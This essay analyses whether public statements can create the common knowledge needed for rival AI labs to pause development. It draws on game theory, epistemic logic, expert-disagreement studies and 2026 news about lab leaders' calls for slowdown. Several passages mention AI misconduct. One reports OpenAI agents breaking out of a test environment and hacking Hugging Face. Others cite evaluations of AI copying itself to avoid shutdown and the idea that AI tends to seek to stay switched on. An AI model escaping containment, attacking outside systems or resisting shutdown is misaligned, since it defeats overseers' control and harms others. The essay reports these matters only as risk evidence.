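Suppose an evaluator broadcasts news of the danger, and the broadcast reaches each lab independently with probability 99%. When both labs hear it, each is 99% confident that both did. Since each knows the other would reason this way, each is also at least 99% confident that the other has this confidence, and so on at every further level. The labs then have common 99% belief in the danger, and if each plans to pause on hearing the broadcast, pausing is worth 3.96.

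With a public broadcast, the doubt stays at 1% because neither lab is waiting for a reply. In the electronic mail game, one lab is always waiting, and if no reply comes, its last message and the other lab's reply are about equally likely to have been lost. One public event can therefore make coordination possible when a hundred private confirmations cannot. The labs might still not pause, because if each expects the other to ignore the broadcast, both do best to continue.

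This gives a way to estimate how much inattentive or sceptical readers weaken a signed statement. Suppose A thinks it 90% likely that B has read the statement, and 80% likely that B will pause if so. A is then 72% confident that B has read it and will pause, which is just short of the threshold. If a pause involves four other labs, each independently 90% likely to join, the chance that all four join is only 66%, but the chance of getting enough of them rises to 95% if any three would be sufficient. Organisers who cannot reach or persuade everybody may do better to design a plan that still works without a few labs than to keep seeking the last signatures.

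### The sailboat

Lederman (2017), in an article also called *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that two people lack common knowledge even when they stand in front of the same object rather than relying on a broadcast that might go unheard. In his example, two perfect reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. They can see each other's faces and a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall. The hosts replace the boat with another chosen at random. If the new mast is taller than 100 cm and both contestants press a button, each wins $1,000. A contestant who presses alone, or who presses when the new mast is 100 cm or shorter, pays $100. Today's mast is 300 cm tall, so obviously both should press.

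But people's eyesight varies a little. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks slightly shorter to Columba. He also knows that if it does, then for all she knows it looks slightly shorter still to him. Each step lowers the height a little, and enough steps bring it below 100 cm. So it is not common knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, even though anyone can see that it is. Lederman extends the argument to sounds, which people also hear slightly differently. By the same reasoning, two people who listen to an announcement together lack common knowledge that anybody spoke words at all.

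One reply is to deny the premise about eyesight, since in many cases we may know that a thing looks the same to somebody else. Bozdag and Roy accept the premise and defend Lewis's version of common knowledge instead. Say the margin of error is 10 cm. Roman cannot rule out that the mast is 290 cm tall, and if it were, Columba would have reason to believe that it was between 280 and 300. But failing to rule out a height is not a reason to believe it, so Roman has no reason to think that Columba's range starts at 280. Repeating the step therefore takes the possibilities below 100 cm without lowering the heights that Roman and Columba have reason to believe.

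This seems a good defence of Lewis, but Bozdag and Roy assume that the contestants' shared view of the stage is a basis for common knowledge. Readers of a web page have to guess who else has read it, so they may lack the reasons that Lewis's account requires.

Given the margins assumed in the article, Lederman's argument also does not work against anyone who asks for fewer than 37 levels of knowledge, and few people would insist on more. In the electronic mail game, though, no finite number of levels is enough, so we cannot assume that a lower number will lead to coordination.

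Lederman thinks the whole search for levels is misguided. Knowing that the other person will press the button makes it rational to press it too, and people can learn that from experience. Pedestrians avoid walking into each other without reasoning about what the other thinks they think. The thesis makes the same point with an angel who visits each general separately and truthfully tells him that the other will attack. Both should then attack, though neither knows what the other has heard. If the angel instead announced to both that B had received A's message, that wouldn't help a general who was unsure whether it was enough to make the other attack.

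Lederman is also wary of common *p*-belief, because the results that support it usually assume that the players are commonly certain of other things, such as the payoffs and one another's rationality. The broadcast example has this weakness, since it assumes that both labs know the payoffs and the 99%. But a lab can act without the infinite series, provided it is at least 75% confident that the other lab will pause, and that confidence can come from any good evidence.

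On this view, a reader who missed or doubted the statement matters only if others expect that reader to act differently as a result. The signatures are useful as evidence of what the signatories will do. Predicting this is harder than predicting what a pedestrian will do, because Lederman's pedestrians have met thousands of other pedestrians, while the frontier labs have little experience of pausing together.

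### Degrees of publicity

Demski reaches a similar conclusion and adds that common knowledge can make people worse off. Suppose Alice and Bob each name an amount between $0 and $100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it gets an extra $10 unless they tie. Each does best by naming slightly less than the other, so players with common knowledge of each other's rationality end up at $0. Real people usually do much better, perhaps because each is unsure how far the other will follow this reasoning.

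Demski suggests replacing common knowledge with common *p*-belief, or with a standard under which a given percentage of a group knows the fact, but thinks repeated dealings explain more real coordination than either. One reader replied that "creating common knowledge" on a forum should be understood as making knowledge more common, which is a matter of degree. Demski objected that newcomers will take the phrase literally, and that people who mean the weaker claim should say that instead. The Center for AI Safety's hope of creating common knowledge with its 2023 statement is most plausible in the weaker sense. A person who missed the statement makes its message a little less public, but does not cancel its effect on those who read it.

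Another reader proposed a solution to the electronic mail game. Sensible people would not count confirmations for ever, and might treat "five or more" as a single case. A lab that has received at least five messages can be at least 99% sure that the other has too, so both can pause. A further comment pointed out that each lab then has to be confident that the other will also stop counting, so the regress remains but now concerns how the labs think rather than what they know.

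Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, disagrees with Lederman about whether higher levels matter. In *Unrolling social metacognition* (2018), he argues that people track many levels at once by packing them into feelings. In his example, Alex leaves the milk out, Bailey disapproves, and Alex feels judged. After several such episodes, Alex decides that Bailey is "a downer". Charlie thinks this is unfair and considers Alex a snob, and Bailey finds Charlie welcoming. Bailey's warm feeling implicitly concerns what Charlie feels about what Alex feels about what Bailey feels, and Critch counts six levels in it. Nobody holds all six in mind, because they are spread across three people.

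Critch calls such attitudes "hype" when they are positive and no longer match the facts, and borrows the word "miasma" for the negative kind. The remedy is to put ideas where people can see one another looking at them, such as in a meeting, a widely discussed post or a document the parties write together. Critch reports settling conflicts this way at least 30 times, with at least seven people. This is personal experience with no comparison group, and one reviewer who admired the post noted that it gives little argument that such long chains are common.

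If Critch is right, people already use labels such as "hype" before a statement on AI risk appears. Someone who dismisses the statement as hype is judging what the signatories want others to think, and may pass that label on to people who never read the text. Adding names would not do much to persuade such a reader. It might help more if the signatories publicly explained what they expect and answered objections.

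### When the parties are machines

Halpern and Moses had computers in mind, and their logic applies to AI systems that have to act together. They write *K*ᵢφ for "agent *i* knows φ". For a group *G*, two further operators express what the group knows:

- *E*φ, "everyone in *G* knows φ", means that *K*ᵢφ holds for every member *i*.
- *C*φ, "φ is common knowledge in *G*", means that *E*φ, *EE*φ, *EEE*φ and so on all hold.

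Knowledge here works as in Aumann's model, so a machine can know a fact without having computed it or being aware of it.

The infinite list in the definition of *C* has a compact equivalent, the fixed-point rule:

*C*φ ↔ *E*(φ ∧ *C*φ).

φ is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both that φ is true and that it is common knowledge. It follows that no one in the group can acquire common knowledge before the others, which is why timing causes so much trouble. By a companion rule, if an event never happens without everyone knowing that it has happened, then it is common knowledge whenever it happens. This gives a practical way to establish common knowledge.

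Machines can sometimes satisfy this condition where people cannot. If several processors share one memory, and their knowledge consists of what is in it, then anything that one of them knows is immediately common knowledge. Lederman's argument from eyesight is also weaker here, because two programs that read the same stored digits get exactly the same input. Designers can also create common knowledge by giving every processor the same rules before it joins the system. But once agents with separate memories send messages over an unreliable network, they face the same problem as the generals. Halpern and Moses suggest that designers should then aim for something weaker, such as having all agents act within a fixed time of one another. In some systems, agents can also safely assume common knowledge they don't strictly have, provided that nothing they will ever encounter could contradict the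 assumption.

In *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used common knowledge to coordinate agents that each see only part of their surroundings. When agents can work out part of what the others see, they can each identify the same set of shared facts without exchanging messages. Each agent can then apply a joint policy that depends only on those facts and reach the same plan as the others. If the group shares too little, the decision passes to smaller groups, which may share more, or to individual agents. In battles from the video game StarCraft II, the method did better than the alternatives the researchers tested. It avoids the generals' problem by using what agents can already see in common, but it also requires them to have trained together, which agents from rival companies would not have done.

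*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) applies Aumann's work on agreement to people and AI systems. It treats alignment as getting a group of humans and machines to agree approximately, and with high probability, on a list of objectives. Nayebi proved that the minimum communication this requires becomes prohibitive as the number of objectives or participants grows, however rational and powerful the participants are. Trying to encode every human value would therefore be intractable, and people would have to decide which objectives matter most before the machines could agree with them.

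## Whether shared concern leads to agreement and restraint

People can discuss a question at length and still disagree widely. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. Eleven were specialists concerned about the risk, and eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls.

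*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), which the institute published in 2024, reports that the median sceptic initially put the risk at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

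The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the exchange cannot show how common each view is. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those invited. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Most knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggests explaining the concepts better, which may help, but the sceptics in the eight-week exchange learned the arguments and hardly changed their views.

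Experts' answers also depend on how fast they expect AI to improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller disasters. Experts gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

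### Why the theorem does not bring them together

Under Aumann's theorem, people with the same prior cannot disagree once their posteriors are common knowledge. The participants in the 2023 exchange knew roughly what the other side thought, so at least one of the theorem's other conditions must have failed.

Common priors are the most obvious candidate. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both groups knew the same history but disagreed about which part of it AI resembles, which looks more like a difference in priors than in evidence. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper about groups in which any member can act alone, also identifies the assumption of identical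 priors as a weak point in applying the theorem to real disputes.

The two groups also didn't fully trust each other's reasoning, which made each group's forecasts weaker evidence to the other. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. One reader of the results thought that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records is probably too weak. The concerned group could answer that those records mostly come from questions about the next few years.

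The third condition is that people report their views honestly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If so, outsiders who compare public statements will misjudge how worried these people are.

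In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson drew the harsher conclusion that most disagreements are dishonest, largely because people deceive themselves. They argued that honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree, and that people who do so typically assume that they reason better than others. The 2023 exchange fits this argument well. After eight weeks with eleven specialists whose median estimate was never below 20%, the median sceptic's estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points. But sceptics who really do have different priors could behave the same way without deceiving themselves.

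### Agreeing on what to do

People can coordinate on an action without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should accept the measure if its downsides are less than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who puts it at 0.12% should accept it if they are less than 0.06% as bad. The second limit is much lower, but 0.06% of everything people stand to lose is still a lot, and many of the sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. The two groups might therefore both support outside tests before a model's release but disagree about a pause of several years.

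They could also agree in advance how to respond to a particular test result. One question that mattered to both groups was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Both groups could support a plan to slow down after such a finding without accepting each other's forecasts.

Researchers may also want the same thing for different reasons. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI and found that most were not fixated on existential threats (*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). In a later survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The surveys asked different people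 different questions, but their results are compatible because someone can want slower development without expecting extinction.

### When each lab gains by breaking a pause

Even full agreement about the danger may not lead both labs to pause. Suppose that in the game between the two labs, a lab that continues while the other pauses gets 5 instead of 3, because it takes the paused lab's customers and staff.

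| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A continues** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to A and continuing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. Continuing is worth more for every possible *p*, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Common knowledge of the danger does not give either side a reason to pause unless it changes the payoffs.

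Each lab also has reason to distrust the other's promises, because a lab that means to continue now gains 2 if it persuades the other to pause.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the labs see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. But a lab in the original game would want that assurance too, since pausing alone is the worst outcome in both tables, so we can't infer which game a lab is in from its refusal to go first. The games differ in what a lab would do if it were sure everyone else had stopped.

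### Ways to make restraint pay

Cooperation can be worthwhile because the labs will meet again. Suppose they play the game every year, and that if either breaks the pause, both continue development from then on. The lab that breaks it gets 5 instead of 4 that year, but 3 instead of 4 in every later year. If the chance of another round is always at least 50%, keeping the pause is at least as good as breaking it. But the first lab to build self-improving AI might gain a large and lasting lead. If that made breaking the pause worth 10 instead of 5, the chance of another round would have to be at least 86%. If the lead ended the competition, there would be no later rounds in which to punish the lab that broke the pause.

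This also depends on each lab noticing when the other cheats. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that frontier labs give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators inside both companies could reduce how long a lab can benefit from secretly continuing.

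An enforceable agreement could change the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for continuing while the other lab paused would reduce the payoff for doing so from 5 to 3, which restores the original coordination game. Each lab would still need confidence that the other would pause, so public statements would matter again. If the penalty were more than 3 and applied to any lab that continued, pausing would be best whatever the other lab did.

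Employees' incentives may differ from their employers'. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers pledge to stop capability work for some months if enough of their peers across all the frontier labs make the same pledge. Nobody would have to stop alone, although the companies could try to replace those who stopped.

Supporters of public statements also reply that nobody wins a race that ends in catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each lab's payoff by 10 and happens with probability *q* unless both labs pause. Continuing alone is then worth 5 − 10*q*, which is less than 4 if *q* is above 10%. If *q* is 20%, the final median of the concerned forecasters, pausing is worth 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) to A and continuing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*). A does better by pausing if *p* is more than 3/4, the same threshold as in the original game.

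Disagreement about probability matters because the game remains a prisoner's dilemma at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%. It matters less if the labs think a catastrophe would be far worse. If the loss were 1,000, even a sceptical lab would be in a coordination game, but it would need to be about 94% confident that the other lab would pause before doing so itself.

Fear can also push a lab to race. Coxon said that staff at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. A lab that believes this thinks continuing makes the world safer, and may race harder the more it worries.

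### The September statements

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in a post that accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

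These people had evidently not taken in the 2023 statement, which had made the concern public more than three years earlier. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had already found that online searches for "AI extinction" remained very low after the statement. They also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about risks to jobs and children did best. The statement may have created common knowledge among people who follow AI, but it did not do so among the public.

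Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, as Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's post came at the right time, because voters had turned against data centres that year over matters such as electricity bills. This partly supports Trippenbach and colleagues' view that everyday concerns mobilise people, although the post itself warned of extinction.

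On Saturday 12 September, at 10 a.m. in New York, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of the replies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct at 7 p.m. Within nine hours, the leaders of four rival labs had publicly endorsed a slower pace, and each could see the others' endorsements.

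They had not agreed on what to do. Hassabis said the details needed working out. Altman said AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

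### What had happened by December

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within days, and the government did not impose one. Yet *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that between 55% and 77% of Americans said in 2026 polls that AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Whatever its merits, the suit shows that a public exchange that lets rivals rely on one another can also look like collusion, which is a difficulty for the whole strategy. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman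 had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Meta and the four labs' parent companies, later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These steps may make cheating easier to detect, but they don't themselves limit how fast anyone trains a model.

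The companies kept releasing models after the September statements. Meta introduced Muse Wonder in October, and by mid-November the research group Epoch AI was comparing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). These releases are a poor test of whether the statements had any effect, since the companies may have begun training the models before September. But one group estimated in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

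The clearest sign of restraint came on 30 November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same day, OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the whole industry.

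So one lab did slow down, for a few weeks and on one model, but it is much harder to show that the September statements were the reason. OpenAI had already paused training in July, after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said the breach forced the pause. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a lull among the leading labs without any formal agreement. The lull did not last at OpenAI, which told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

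Martin attributes the wider change in mood to the Hugging Face attack, evidence that people had tried to use AI for biological weapons, and accumulating warnings. The midterm elections were also less than two months away, and politicians were threatening much stricter rules. Any of these could have prompted four executives to speak at once. But the speed of their replies, and especially Musk's change of position, suggests that Amodei's essay made it easier for the others to speak. There is little sign that it made them confident enough in one another to slow down together. Anthropic's delay doesn't show such confidence either, because Anthropic acted alone.

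### The case against publicity

Critics suspected the companies' motives. Hubinger's post came weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people saw it as fear marketing. That would have been a risky way to sell shares, since AI stocks fell after the September statements and Altman delayed OpenAI's own offering. The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss because the companies could sincerely fear AI and also benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. One reader quoted by InfoQ accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting federal protection before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers and China. A disadvantage that a lab accepts before its rivals do, such as Anthropic's delay, is better evidence of sincerity than another endorsement.

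In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) argues that figures such as Hubinger's 10% sound scientific but have no data behind them. Repetition can make such figures seem better supported than they are, through two kinds of cascade that Lichtenberg describes. In an availability cascade, a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. In an information cascade, people set aside their own judgement and copy those who spoke earlier. True warnings can spread in these ways too, so we can't infer much from a warning's popularity about whether it is right. If Musk, Altman and Hassabis were partly following Amodei, their four endorsements were weaker evidence than four independent ones would have been.

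China's absence limits even a sincere agreement among American labs. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Amodei accepted that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, because Chinese projects that had not slowed would otherwise pull ahead. He hoped that rival governments might at least agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, and eventually to a speed limit on self-improving AI, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles. One expert told CNA, in *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating those treaties.

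Finally, people who hear a warning that AI is powerful enough to kill everyone also learn how much power its owner might have. In the game where a catastrophe means a loss of 10, a lab that puts the risk at 20% would rather join a pause than continue alone. If the same warning convinces the lab that winning is worth 7 instead of 5, it will prefer to continue alone unless it thinks the risk is above 30%. President Trump answered the calls for a slowdown in September by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".
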